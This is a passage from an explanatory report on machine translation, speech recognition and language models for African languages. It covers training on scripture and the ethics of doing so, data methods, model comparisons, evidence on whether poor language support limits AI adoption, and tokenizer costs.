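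### When Google Translate prophesied

In 2018, users found that Google Translate turned nonsense in some languages into religious prophecy. Typing "dog" 19 times and translating it from Maori produced a warning that the world was "increasingly approaching the end times and Jesus' return", Jon Christian reported for Motherboard, a technology news site. Repetitions of "ag" in Somali gave phrases about cubits and the "sons of Gershon". By 21 July, Fortune had also covered the story in *Google Translate's AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies* (Kelleher, 2018).

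A Google spokesperson said that nonsense input had generated nonsense, and declined to say whether the training text included religious works. Alexander Rush, a Harvard researcher, said that a neural system is built to produce something that looks like human language, so when the input is unlike anything in its training, the output can be fluent but unrelated to the input. Sean Colbath, who worked on machine translation at BBN Technologies, said that the strangest results came from languages with little translated text, such as Somali, Hawaiian and Maori. He said Google might have trained on the Bible in those languages, and the system might have been reproducing pieces of it.

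Together, these explanations fit how translation systems work. A string of "ag" has no meaning, so it gives the system almost no guidance, and the output depends on which English words followed each other in the Somali training pairs. Motherboard also considered pranks by Google employees or by users who submitted false corrections. Rush thought Google's filters would probably have caught the false corrections, and pranks don't readily explain why the Somali output resembled particular verses in Exodus and Numbers.

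But the Bible can't be the whole explanation. The Maori output also included a reference to the Doomsday Clock, which American atomic scientists introduced in 1947, so it more likely drew on a modern religious article. Google's training text was never public, and the example that Motherboard sent to the company soon stopped working.

### Why speech recognition may be different

However, Meta's *Introducing speech-to-text, text-to-speech, and more for 1,100+ languages* (2023) reports that training a group of speech models on religious recordings did not make their transcripts much more religious. Meta trained the models, called Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS), on recordings of people reading the New Testament in more than 1,100 languages, with an average of 32 hours in each.

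To check, Meta's researchers listed words in each of 51 languages that were at least twice as frequent in the religious training text as on the web. They then transcribed recordings of Wikipedia sentences with MMS models and with models trained on similar Wikipedia recordings. On average, the listed words' share of the transcripts was only 0.7 percentage points higher for the MMS models than for the others.

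Meta attributes this to its method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The model divides a recording into slices of about a fiftieth of a second and labels each with a character or a blank. A rule then merges repeated characters and removes the blanks, so that "bb-oo-ok", with hyphens for the blanks, becomes "book". Unlike a translation system, the model does not use the text it has already written, so it has less opportunity to continue a familiar phrase. The sound also limits its choice of words. "Book" sounds nothing like "scroll", but a translation system could correctly translate the Luganda word *ekitabo* as either.

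This explanation is plausible, but Meta did not test it by training another kind of recogniser on the same recordings. The measurement was also crude, because the English list included words such as "you", "that" and "they", and a total made up largely of common words can hide errors in rare religious ones. In Persian, the MMS model produced the words for "Jesus" and "spirit" four times in all, while the comparison model never produced either. Hutchinson criticises the analysis for giving few details and relying on a single comparison dataset based on Wikipedia.

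The result may not apply to newer recognisers either. Meta's later system, Omnilingual ASR, has a CTC version and a version that generates text as a language model does. The second version should be more accurate in languages with little data, but it can also draw on the phrasing of its training text, much as a translation system can.

### The ethics of treating scripture as data

Few researchers who use scripture discuss whether they should. Hutchinson, who works at Google, searched the main archive of papers on language technology and found thousands that mention the Bible or the Quran. Those that described the Bible mostly praised its size, its convenience and the number of languages it is available in, and rarely mentioned that it was religious. Of 88 Bible papers that Hutchinson examined, 48% concerned Indigenous languages.

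Consent is the most concrete issue. A copyright owner's permission, which Masakhane sought for JW300 and did not get, covers only one of the parties involved. Translators, the people who read scripture aloud for recordings and the wider community of speakers may also have views. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, Pine (2026), the Endangered Languages Project and the First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public body in British Columbia, object to Meta's use of scripture recordings in four Indigenous languages of Canada. They argue that Meta apparently broke the supplier's terms, and that it released synthetic voices without the knowledge or permission of the people who had made the recordings.

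The objection is stronger for synthetic speech than for speech recognition. Meta notes that its data often contained only one speaker per language, which made the data convenient for building a synthetic voice. Such a voice may sound like an identifiable person, who may since have died. Meta's researchers consulted Christian ethicists, who concluded that most Christians would not consider the New Testament too sacred for machine learning. That conclusion does not cover the use of the readers' voices or the wishes of speakers who are not Christian.

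Another concern is the worldview in texts translated to win converts. Hutchinson cites the Kenyan legal scholar Mutua, who argues that Christianity and Islam did not compete with African religions on equal terms, because missionaries sometimes made schooling and medical care conditional on conversion. Mutua calls the result cultural genocide. Hutchinson thinks the term fits some cases but is too strong for others, since many communities adapted the new religion to their own beliefs.

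Religious text can divide a community. *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (Mager, Mager and colleagues, 2023) reports that Christians using a newly translated Bible set off a conflict in Zoquipan, the first author's community in Mexico. The case helps explain why speakers might object to religious training text, but it is weak evidence of harm from a system trained on it, because no translation software was involved.

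Much of this debate concerns Indigenous peoples in the Americas and Australia, and it applies unevenly to Africa. Many speakers of Twi or Yoruba are Christians who regard the Bible in their language as their own, while most speakers of Hausa, Somali and Wolof are Muslims. In Hausa, Christians call Jesus *Yesu* and Muslims call him *Isa*. A system trained mainly on Christian publications in Hausa would probably write *Yesu* even for Muslim readers. Adding translations of the Quran to the training data might correct this imbalance, but many Muslims have reservations about translating the Quran at all. Hutchinson found that none of the surveyed papers that tested translation systems on the Quran discussed the ethics of doing so.

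Researchers have reached different conclusions about using religious text. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) describes a project that left it out and used only works whose authors had agreed. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024) accepts the Bible for contained laboratory experiments but rules out its use in a public system unless the community explicitly agrees. Hutchinson asks researchers to talk to the religious communities concerned and to state their own relationship to the religion, but does not propose a ban.

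Defenders of training on scripture usually argue, with some reason, that it is better than nothing, because without the Bible hundreds of languages would have no parallel text. Hutchinson also notes that some Indigenous communities have used Bible translations to keep their languages alive. But the Kiriol results suggest that a system trained on scripture alone may be close to useless for everyday sentences. A bad system can also do more harm than none, because readers who would notice three locusts in a political report may not notice a wrong dose in a medical leaflet.

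The case for training on scripture is stronger when training on everyday text follows, as it did for Tswana. At the rate the SSA-COMET team paid its translators, 2,500 sentences of everyday text would cost about $1,200. Once that text exists, leaving the Bible out makes little difference in many languages. In the 2022 experiment, leaving it out would have lowered BLEU scores for translation from English or French by half a point or less for Luo and Wolof, but by seven points for Tswana.

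Rowe and colleagues used religious text but share their corpus only with academic researchers who ask, partly because of the publishers' copyright and partly to keep it out of large multilingual models that nobody in Guinea-Bissau has agreed to. The restriction also excludes developers in Bissau who have no university post.

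## What has narrowed the gap, and by how much?

A final round of training on everyday sentences corrects some of the bias in a system trained on scripture, but the system has to learn the language first. To get more out of existing text, developers train one model on many languages, search the web for sentences with the same meaning in different languages, or generate missing translations by machine. They also pay people to translate text and record speech. The largest measured gains have been in a few dozen languages that already had some text.

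### Sharing one model among many languages

Joint training lets a small language benefit from its relatives. A model that has learned *ngiyakuthanda*, "I love you" in Zulu, already has most of the Xhosa version, *ndiyakuthanda*. The developer has to decide how often each language comes up in training. If the program picked sentence pairs at random, a language with few pairs would hardly ever appear, so developers often raise its share with temperature sampling:

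pᵢ = nᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ nⱼ^(1/T)

Here pᵢ is the chance that the next training example comes from language i, nᵢ is the number of pairs in that language, and T is the temperature, which the developer chooses. At T = 1, each language is sampled in proportion to its share of the pairs. Higher temperatures bring the languages' chances closer together.

Suppose a developer has 100 million sentence pairs for Spanish and 32,000 for Fon, about as many Fon pairs as JW300 contained. The ratio is 3,125 to 1, and Fon makes up 0.03% of the examples. With T = 5, the ratio becomes the fifth root of 3,125, or 5 to 1, and Fon's share rises to about 17%.

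The extra Fon examples are all repeats. Over 100 million training examples, the model would see each Fon pair about 520 times, often enough to memorise it. Fon would also take up training time that could have gone to Spanish. The model uses the same internal numbers for both languages, so an adjustment that improves one can make the other worse. This competition for capacity is worst in small models.

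Another method, UniMax, divides training as evenly as possible among languages but limits how often each text is repeated. *Lugha-Llama*, a Princeton adaptation of Meta's Llama to African languages, was trained on each text at most four times, a limit that earlier work had found harmless. In the example above, that limit would give Fon 128,000 examples, or 0.13% of the total. The model would no longer memorise the Fon pairs, but it would see very little Fon.

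Balancing the languages in a model's training text doesn't always improve the model. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (Lombard, Mawere and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Cape Town, describes a model with 125 million parameters for South Africa's 11 official written languages. Afrikaans and English made up 84% of its training text and Ndebele 0.02%. When the team limited Afrikaans and English to a quarter each, the model did worse on later tasks. But if the team did this by leaving text out, the corpus would have shrunk from 3.8 billion tokens to about 1.2 billion, so the smaller amount of text may explain the worse results.

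Fine-tuning the same model on several languages had mixed results. Its score for finding names in Xhosa sentences fell from 48.4 with Xhosa examples alone to 24.8 with Zulu and Tswana added, possibly because the languages had to share the model's limited capacity. Its score for sorting Xhosa news by topic rose from 73.2 to 78.5 with joint training. Lombard and colleagues attribute this rise to closely related Bantu languages, but they list only English and Xhosa training data for that task. The English examples probably taught the model more about the topics than about Xhosa.

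In speech recognition, careful training has recovered much of the accuracy lost when several languages share one model. In *DONDO*, Azunre, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) trained recognisers for 27 language varieties from six African countries. They adapted a shared model with large adjustments at first, then with progressively smaller ones. The shared models matched strong single-language models and in several cases beat them.

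### NLLB-200 and its successors

Meta released its translation model NLLB-200 in July 2022 and counted 55 of the model's roughly 200 languages as African, when widely used translation tools covered fewer than 25. *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (Gritta, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained it on about 18 billion sentence pairs. Meta collected many of these pairs from the web by using an encoder to turn sentences in different languages into lists of numbers, then pairing the sentences whose numbers were closest. It also paid people to translate a few thousand sentences in some of the smallest languages. To reduce competition between languages for the model's capacity, the largest version sent each token through only some parts of the network, so that different languages could use different parts.

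Meta reported that NLLB-200's BLEU scores were 44% higher on average than those of the best earlier systems. It also asked bilingual raters to score from 1 to 5 how well the translations kept the meaning. Of the 55 translation directions they rated, 38 averaged above 4 and 52 above 3. These directions involved languages from many parts of the world, so these counts don't show how good the African translations were. Two years after its release, NLLB-200 still beat GPT-4o in tests on African languages.

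Google Translate added 24 languages in May 2022, ten of them African, using a method that needed text in each language but no translations. In June 2024 it added 110 more with the help of PaLM 2, a Google language model. About a quarter of those were African, including Fon, Wolof and Luo.

A language's inclusion in a translation service is a poor guide to translation quality. In *The African Languages Lab*, Wang, Ajibola and colleagues (2025) tested Google Translate from English into 22 African languages and found chrF++ scores ranging from 21 for Yoruba to 76 for Swahili. Their table has no Google scores for Fon or Wolof and treats both as unsupported, although Google had added them the year before.

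Meta's newer system, described in *Omnilingual MT* (Costa-jussà, 2026), covers more than 1,600 languages. One version is built on Llama 3, which Meta trained further on text in many languages, and it looks up related examples when it translates a sentence. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched or beat a general model with 70 billion. The general models could often understand a poorly supported language but not write it. Meta's models can write coherently in many more languages, though a coherent translation can still be wrong. Costa-jussà considers understanding close to solved across the 1,600 languages. Writing remains harder, as it was in the FLORES-200 results.

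Google released open translation models in January 2026. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Gemma 3 on machine-made and human translations, then using reinforcement learning to favour outputs that scored highest on automatic quality metrics. This method depends on the metrics being accurate, and their accuracy is a particular problem in African languages. Google had people rate the translations for ten language pairs and used automatic scores for 55.

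### Finding sentence pairs and making them up

Pairs collected from the web cost little, and people wrote at least some of the text, but most of the pairs are of little use. Gritta and colleagues, at the research arm of the cryptocurrency company Tether, gathered 427 million pairs in 19 African languages from public collections. They fine-tuned a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on the whole collection, about 45 billion tokens, and it scored 0.528 on SSA-COMET, the learned metric for African languages. When they used only the pairs that three learned metrics rated best, which came to 1.8 billion tokens, the model scored 0.530, so the other 96% of the tokens had added nothing measurable.

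Better language identifiers should also reduce the waste, since many bad pairs result from a wrong language label. CommonLingua, a small identifier from the French company Pleias and the mobile operators' association GSMA, covers 61 African languages. Its F1 score on the web text in CommonLID was 0.79 out of 1, more than 0.10 higher than other leading identifiers. It is only 8 megabytes, so a small team could run it over its own collection.

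Back-translation needs no existing sentence pairs. A developer takes a real Luganda sentence, has a machine translate it into English, and trains a new system to translate the English back into the original. The machine's mistakes are in the English, so the new system still learns to write real Luganda. Untranslated Luganda text is also much easier to find than translated text.

Gritta and colleagues used NLLB-200 to translate African-language web text into English and English documents into African languages. The English documents add new subjects, but their African-language translations contain NLLB-200's mistakes. After filtering, these translated pairs raised the small Qwen model's score to 0.632, compared with 0.530 with filtered web pairs.

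The evidence for filtering is less convincing. The team used SSA-COMET both to help choose training pairs and to judge the results. For translation from English, filtering improved the SSA-COMET score by 4.3% over a random selection of synthetic pairs, but it improved chrF++, which was not used for filtering, by only 0.7%. In another experiment, the team rated pairs in the opposite direction from the one used in training. The score on MetricX, another of the filtering metrics, got 12% worse, while chrF++ hardly changed. The filters may have selected the kind of sentence that these metrics score highly.

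In reply, Gritta and colleagues point out that chrF++ and SSA-COMET rank the tested systems in almost the same order. They also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compare translations from three of the systems, and the results matched the automatic ranking. This is good evidence that the finished models beat much weaker ones, but it doesn't settle whether a 4% difference between two filters is real. The study also didn't ask speakers of the languages to rate the translations.

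Generating synthetic text also requires a model that can already write the language. CLEAR Global, a language-access nonprofit, asked large language models to write sentences in Kanuri, which is spoken around Lake Chad. Some models wrote in Hausa instead. A developer who doesn't read Kanuri could easily train on the Hausa sentences by mistake.

### More pretraining, and what it displaces

Developers can also continue pretraining an existing general model on text in an African language. This needs no translations and can improve everything the model does in that language, including conversation and summarising.

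*AfriqueLLM* (2026) applied this to versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, using about 26 billion tokens. The developers aimed for roughly a billion tokens in each of the larger languages, so they used about a fifth of the available Afrikaans text and repeated some of the Amharic. In Gritta and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored 0.551 on FLORES-200, while Google's largest TranslateGemma, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.546.

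Reasoning has improved less. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports school mathematics scores for Gemma 3 4B before and after continued pretraining. With eight worked examples in the prompt, its average score across ten African languages rose by half, from 6.4% to 9.6%, but the model still failed about nine problems in ten. Without examples, its Amharic score fell from 10% to 8%.

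Fine-tuning a model only on African languages makes it worse at others. When Gritta and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5, its average error score on 38 Asian and European languages rose by 86%. Adding 24 million examples in those languages limited the increase to about 10% and also slightly improved translation of African languages.

The same training also improved the model in all eight African languages that the team left out of the training data and then tested, with large gains in Northern Sotho, Bambara and Akan. The training data included Tswana and Southern Sotho, which are closely related to Northern Sotho, but no close relative of Bambara. Nigerian Pidgin, one of the eight, may not have been new to the model, because the paper lists it among both the trained and the unseen languages.

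### What a few hundred examples can teach

A few thousand news sentences improved translation a lot in 2022, and several teams have since tested how much small, clean datasets help with other tasks. In *Bridging the Gap*, Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 versions of Llama 3 70B, a Meta model from 2024. They paid people to translate a common-sense test and three sets of medical exam questions into eight African languages, and added existing translations in Afrikaans, Zulu and Xhosa.

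Fine-tuning in a language raised scores in that language by 5.6% on average, apparently meaning percentage points. The average hides a wide range:

| Tested on | Gain after training on 200 college medicine questions | Gain after training on common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 17.4 | 1.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 9.4 | 6.4 |
| Virology | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Common sense | 1.2 | 2.7 |

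The college medicine questions contain about 13,000 words in English, too few to teach a model much Shona or Bambara. They more likely taught it how to approach multiple-choice questions in a language it already partly understood. This would also explain why training in one African language raised scores in the others, by 2.9 on average, and why the medical questions raised reading comprehension scores far more than virology scores.

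The model's clinical knowledge score averaged 40.6% in the African languages before fine-tuning, so a gain of 17 points would bring it to about 58%. GPT-4o scored 70.6% without fine-tuning. An organisation that can't send medical questions to a foreign company might still prefer the weaker model.

Alhanai and colleagues also varied the number and quality of the training questions. Doubling the number from 33 to 66 added 2.3, and replacing "low-quality" questions with "high-quality" ones added 5.4. But GPT-4o assigned those labels by judging how useful each question would be for the target exam, so a badly translated question on the right subject could count as high quality. The result is therefore better evidence for choosing relevant questions than for spending more on translation.

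The project shows why translations need checking. After freelancers translated the common-sense test, other speakers corrected 5% of the items in Southern Sotho and 65% in Shona. Translating and checking roughly a million words cost about $40,000.

Clean data improves translation even in small amounts, but it is scarce. Gritta and colleagues trained one model on 352,000 human-translated pairs and another on about 3 million pairs from AfriNLLB, a curated public collection. The two improved by similar amounts, although the human set had only a ninth as many tokens. Both performed far worse than the model trained on synthetic pairs. AFRIDOC-MT is another small, careful collection, made up of health and technology documents that people translated into five African languages. Because it contains whole documents, researchers can use it to test whether a system keeps its terms consistent across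 paragraphs, which single sentences can't show.

Many languages have a grammar book but no parallel corpus apart from scripture. A project supported by CLEAR Global tested whether language models could learn to translate from such books. In every language tested, the books' translated example sentences alone worked better than the full grammar. When people compared the output with human translations of humanitarian text, they preferred the machine's version for accuracy 35% of the time and for natural wording less than 15%, where equal quality would give 50%. So a grammar book can be worth digitising mainly for its examples, but a speaker still needs to rewrite the machine translations.

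### Hours of speech

Speech data has grown faster than translated text. African Next Voices, supported by a $2.2 million Gates Foundation grant, released 9,000 hours of recordings in 18 languages in late 2025, according to African Business' *Not lost in translation*. If the grant paid for everything, each hour cost about $240. Google followed in February 2026 with WAXAL, an open speech collection in 21 African languages.

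CLEAR Global compiled experiments in which researchers fine-tuned existing speech models, Whisper and Wav2Vec-BERT, on different amounts of audio to measure how much the audio improved speech recognition. The experiments used word error rate, which is like character error rate but counts words instead of characters.

| Language | Model | Hours of training audio | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
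| Kinyarwanda | Whisper | 100 | 10.9% |
| Kinyarwanda | Whisper | 200 | 9.8% |
| Kinyarwanda | Wav2Vec-BERT | 250 | 10.9% |
| Kinyarwanda | Wav2Vec-BERT | 500 | 9.6% |
| Swahili | Wav2Vec-BERT | 200 | 9.7% |
| Swahili | Wav2Vec-BERT | 400 | 8.8% |
| Zulu | Wav2Vec-BERT | 250 | 16.3% |
| Kikuyu | Wav2Vec-BERT | 140 | 25.2% |
| Fulani | Wav2Vec-BERT | 120 | 57% |

CLEAR Global estimated from all its data that each doubling of the audio cuts the error rate by 19.2%, but stressed that the figure is only illustrative. At that rate, halving the errors would take nine or ten times as much audio. In the larger training runs in the table, doubling the audio cut errors by only 10% to 12% in Kinyarwanda and Swahili, so the first hundred or two hundred hours in a language reduce errors much more than the next few hundred. At $240 an hour, 200 hours would cost about $48,000.

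This is a reason to spread recording money across more languages, provided that the recordings are good. The Kikuyu data had audio with no transcript, unexplained tags in the text and two computer encodings of letters such as *ũ*. Adding more of this data improved the model slowly or not at all. The Fulani data had similar problems, although another model, Meta's MMS, brought the language's error rate down to 40%. Zulu's data was better, and CLEAR Global attributes its higher error rate to the language's complex sound system.

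Synthetic speech is cheaper than real recordings, but adding it to them improved recognition of Luo and Chichewa by only about 6%, which still left the models too inaccurate for practical use.

Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) extended speech recognition to more than 1,600 languages, compared with about 1,100 for MMS. *WaxalNet* (2026) fine-tuned Omnilingual ASR on spontaneous speech in 19 African languages. Of the two versions, the one that generates text like a language model had the lower error rate in 18 languages, but it still averaged nearly one error for every three words (31.5%). The Kinyarwanda recordings above were mostly clear, with one speaker and no background noise, so their error rates of about 10% are probably close to the best case.

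The more accurate version is also harder to run. On one thread of an ordinary processor, it needed 10.5 gigabytes of memory and took four to five times as long as the recording. The simpler CTC version needed 3.2 gigabytes and finished in about a quarter of the recording's length, so it is the only one of the two that a clinic with an old laptop could use.

DONDO shows how much speech data still depends on religious texts. Azunre and colleagues trained it mainly on recordings of people reading these texts aloud, because they had clear licences and consistently spelled transcripts in languages with no other transcribed audio.

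### Small models against large ones

News coverage of small African models has overstated the evidence. African Business reports that MzansiLM wrote Xhosa more accurately and fluently than systems over ten times its size. The result comes from one task, turning short database entries into sentences. After fine-tuning on about 3,900 examples, MzansiLM scored 20.7 BLEU, compared with 8.9 for Aya, a multilingual model about a hundred times larger. BLEU doesn't measure fluency directly, and the MzansiLM paper reports no ratings by Xhosa speakers.

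MzansiLM did worse on most other tasks. Its best chrF score for writing Xhosa headlines was 5.7, while Aya scored 15.2. Its reading comprehension scores were close to chance in every language. Lombard and colleagues fairly present the model as a baseline for later research. Their results support training a small model for one narrow task when a few thousand examples of that task exist.

MORENA, from the South African company Vambo AI, has 1.5 billion parameters and covers 12 African languages. A founder said it models African text better than a Google model eight times its size, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026). The claim is based on bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Good prediction usually helps with other tasks, but it doesn't show whether MORENA can translate a sentence or answer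 a question. Vambo AI recommends fine-tuning the model before use.

The company's stronger argument is cost. Training its model took about $40,000 of computing, as 葉 reported in *非洲本土AI模型MORENA問世 擊敗科技巨頭展現成本效益* (2026). Gemma 3 needs about 1.4 times as many tokens as the company's model for the same African text. General models split African words into many pieces because their vocabularies come mostly from other languages. *The African Language Tax* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 uses 9.7 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English, and 2.9 times as many for Zulu. With Llama 4, the Amharic figure fell to 3.1 but the Zulu figure fell only to 2.6, so a vocabulary built for African languages still has an advantage.

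Wang and colleagues at the African Languages Lab fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to translate from English into 31 languages. Its average chrF++ score rose from 8.1 to 31.8, though its score in Fon fell from 10.6 to 9.5. Before fine-tuning, the model's output in many languages needed about ten corrections for every word of the reference translation, which suggests that it kept writing long after the sentence should have ended. Some of the average gain therefore came from learning when to stop, and the gain overstates how much the translations improved.

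In the 22 languages where Google Translate was available, the small fine-tuned model averaged 36.4 and Google Translate averaged 44.1. The fine-tuned model scored higher in six of them, including Twi and Yoruba. The scores may contain errors, because the model's BLEU score in Bambara was higher than its chrF++ score, which is very unusual.

Translation is where small specialised models have their best results. Moslem (2026), in *AfriNLLB*, removed layers from the smallest NLLB-200 and fine-tuned what was left on African languages, which made it much faster with little loss of quality. Gritta and colleagues compared it with their own models and with larger ones. These are average SSA-COMET scores for 19 African languages on FLORES-200 and on BOUQuET, a newer test set that linguists designed:

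| Model | Parameters (billions) | FLORES-200 | BOUQuET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (general) | 122 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| TranslateGemma | 27 | 0.546 | 0.568 |
| AfriqueGemma | 12 | 0.566 | 0.589 |
| AfriNLLB | 0.6 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| NLLB-200 | 3.3 | 0.594 | 0.618 |
| TranslatePsy-AfriSLM, smallest | 0.8 | 0.594 | 0.622 |
| TranslatePsy-AfriSLM, largest | 4 | 0.614 | 0.639 |

The smallest TranslatePsy model matched or beat a general model about 150 times its size, and it is small enough to run on cheap devices. It also matched the NLLB-200 model that generated its training data. But NLLB-200 dates from 2022, and four years of work improved on its FLORES-200 score by only 0.02. On these 19 languages, the main gain since then is that a much smaller model can produce translations of similar quality.

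All the large models in the table are open. Gritta and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to judge translations but not to produce them, so the comparison doesn't show whether a small African-focused model can beat the best commercial systems.

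## Does poor performance keep people from using AI?

AI use is low in much of Africa, and poor output in local languages is one possible reason. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. In South Africa the figure was 23.1%, up from 21.1% in the second half of 2025, IT-Online reported. In Nigeria it was 10.1%. *SA's AI future is leaving millions behind* (Davison, 2026) reports that South Africa ranked ahead of every other African country in the data. In the second quarter, the figure was 18.8% worldwide, 28.8% in the richer Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

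Most people in both South Africa and Nigeria grew up speaking a low-resource language, so language alone can't explain why South Africans use AI more than twice as much as Nigerians. South Africa is much richer, and any estimate of the effect of language has to separate it from differences such as wealth.

### Microsoft's estimate

In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) compared AI use across 147 countries using Microsoft's data. They sorted languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups, mainly by the amount of text in FineWeb2, and assigned each country to the group of its dominant language, which GPT-5 identified from the country's entry in the CIA World Factbook. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people in the low-resource countries used AI, compared with 21.3% in all the others.

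The team then used a weighted regression to make the two groups more comparable. They first estimated each country's probability, p, of having the low-resource label from its GDP per person, access to electricity, internet access and age structure. In the standard method, low-resource countries keep a weight of 1 and every other country gets a weight of p/(1 − p). A country with p = 0.5, which closely resembles the low-resource group, therefore gets a weight of 1, while one with p = 0.02 gets about a fiftieth of that. They then fitted the regression with the same four controls and used it to predict what AI use in the low-resource countries would be if only their language label changed.

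Predicted use was 12.1%, while actual use was about 10%. Misra and colleagues call the 2.1-point difference a shortfall of about 20% because they divide it by actual use. Divided by predicted use, it is 17%. The gap was 11.4 points before adjusting for income, infrastructure and age, so these factors account for about four-fifths of it.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.8 points. Three other statistical methods gave gaps of between 1.7 and 2.3 points, but two of their intervals just included zero. The weighting also reduced the comparison group to the equivalent of only about 21 equally weighted countries. For 2024 the estimated gap was 1.2 points, with an interval that also included zero, and the team found no clear change between the two years.

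### Country averages and individual speakers

The country labels are a bigger problem than the statistics. Nigeria, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo count as high-resource countries, presumably because GPT-5 chose English or French as their dominant language. Ghana and South Africa count as low-resource, although English has much the same role in Ghana as in Nigeria. Indonesia is also labeled low-resource, even though the paper lists Indonesian as mid-resource.

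These labels matter because the study gives more weight to poor comparison countries, many of which are African. It therefore partly compares Malawi and Tanzania with countries such as Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo, where most people also speak low-resource languages. If poor performance deters people in both groups, the comparison understates the effect. Misra and colleagues report that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger effects, which is somewhat reassuring. They also acknowledge lacking good data on second languages.

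The study does not control for schooling, which could affect AI use in several ways. School teaches people to read, leads to jobs in which a chatbot is useful and, in most of Africa, teaches them English or French. A Ghanaian graduate can use ChatGPT in English even if it writes Ewe badly, but someone who left school at ten may need it to work in Ewe. Better Ewe would help that person with the language, but not with reading or finding a use for the tool. In South Africa, AI use already differs by age and education (Botten, 2026, *South Africa's AI divide is widening by age and education*). The study's 2.1 points could therefore include effects of schooling that better language support would not remove.

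The regression controls for the share of people with access to electricity but not for how reliable the supply is, so a household whose power fails every evening counts the same as one with a steady supply. Microsoft's own quarterly report attributes low use in the Global South to unreliable electricity, poor connectivity and a lack of digital skills. It puts basic digital skills at 48.2% there and 70.1% in the Global North, and the regression doesn't control for those skills either.

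The measure of AI use has weaknesses too. Microsoft starts from telemetry, the usage data its software sends back, and adjusts it for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. Microsoft's software runs on most of the world's personal computers but on few phones, and most Africans go online by phone, so the African figures probably depend more on the adjustments. The regression also controls for internet access, so an error in a country's internet figure distorts both its measured AI use and the correction for internet access. The published measure also doesn't distinguish a Yoruba speaker who writes to a chatbot in English from one who writes in Yoruba.

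Other measures give very different answers. In Kenya, 97.5% of online adults said they had used an AI tool in the past month, while another major report put use at 8.7% (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*). The first figure leaves out people who are offline, but that explains only part of the difference. If 40% of Kenyans were online, 97.5% of them would still be 39% of the population. People who answer online surveys may also be unusually keen on new technology. When estimates for a single country differ this much, a two-point gap between groups of countries is hard to measure.

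### Did better Korean and Japanese bring more users?

Following a country over time avoids some of these problems, because schooling and income change slowly. Twelve of the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and early 2026 were in Asia, led by South Korea (up 43%), Thailand (36%) and Japan (34%). Microsoft attributes the growth partly to better performance in local languages.

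South Korea is the best case offered for the idea that poor performance keeps people from using AI. Use there rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean. The evidence for Japan is a series of exam scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 50% of questions correctly in Japanese and 70% in English, while GPT-4o got 80% in Japanese and 89% in English. On a harder exam, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English.

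But the timing in Japan fits poorly, because the GPT-4o scores date from August 2024 and Japanese use accelerated only in early 2026. New models also improved at many things besides language, so a rise in use after a release could have several causes. Microsoft's chart of Japanese use marks the arrival of a popular image generator, and the report also mentions new national policies.

The languages tested also weaken the argument. Microsoft cites an exam translated into 14 languages as evidence of progress. Of the 15 fastest-growing economies, only South Korea, Japan and El Salvador have a main language included in the exam, and models were already good at Spanish. The exam includes Swahili and Yoruba, and models have improved greatly in both, but no African country is among the 15. Laos is one of the 15, with growth of 31%, although Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* had earlier cited Laos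 and Malawi as countries where low-resource languages held back use.

Better language support may still be necessary, even if it is not enough. Nearly all South Koreans were online when chatbots improved in their language, so they could benefit immediately, but a rural Tanzanian without a data plan would not benefit from a chatbot with better Swahili. A fairer test for Africa would compare chatbot use among people with similar schooling and internet access in one country, before and after a widely used chatbot improved in some of their languages but not others.

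### Why the same sentence costs more

Price also seems to affect which AI tools Africans use. The Decoder reported Microsoft's finding that use of DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot, was two to four times higher in Africa than elsewhere, presumably excluding China, where it dominates. People who use free chatbots don't pay for tokens, but developers who build a service on a commercial model usually do. The same message takes more tokens in many African languages than in English.

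The cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build one by starting with single characters or bytes and searching a large sample of text for the pair that most often occurs side by side. They merge this pair into a new unit and repeat the search until the vocabulary reaches a set size, often 100,000 to 260,000 units. In a mostly English sample, "t" and "h" merge early, then "th" and "e", and eventually most common English words become single tokens. Few Zulu sequences occur often enough to get their own unit, so a tokenizer might split *ngiyabathanda* ("I love them") into five pieces, such as *ng-iy-ab-ath-anda*.

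Amharic does worse because of its script. Computers normally store an English letter as one byte and an Amharic character as three. A tokenizer that has learned few Amharic sequences splits the characters into bytes, so the three-character greeting ሰላም (*selam*) can take up to nine tokens.

*The African Language Tax* measured tokens per word in 19 African languages on FLORES-200 sentences. With GPT-5's tokenizer, English averaged 1.22 tokens per word, Zulu 2.75 and Amharic 8.97. The paper divides the African figure by the English one and treats the result as the extra cost of the same meaning. That would be right only if both languages used the same number of words. The full calculation is:

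token ratio = (tokens per word ÷ English tokens per word) × (number of words ÷ number of English words)

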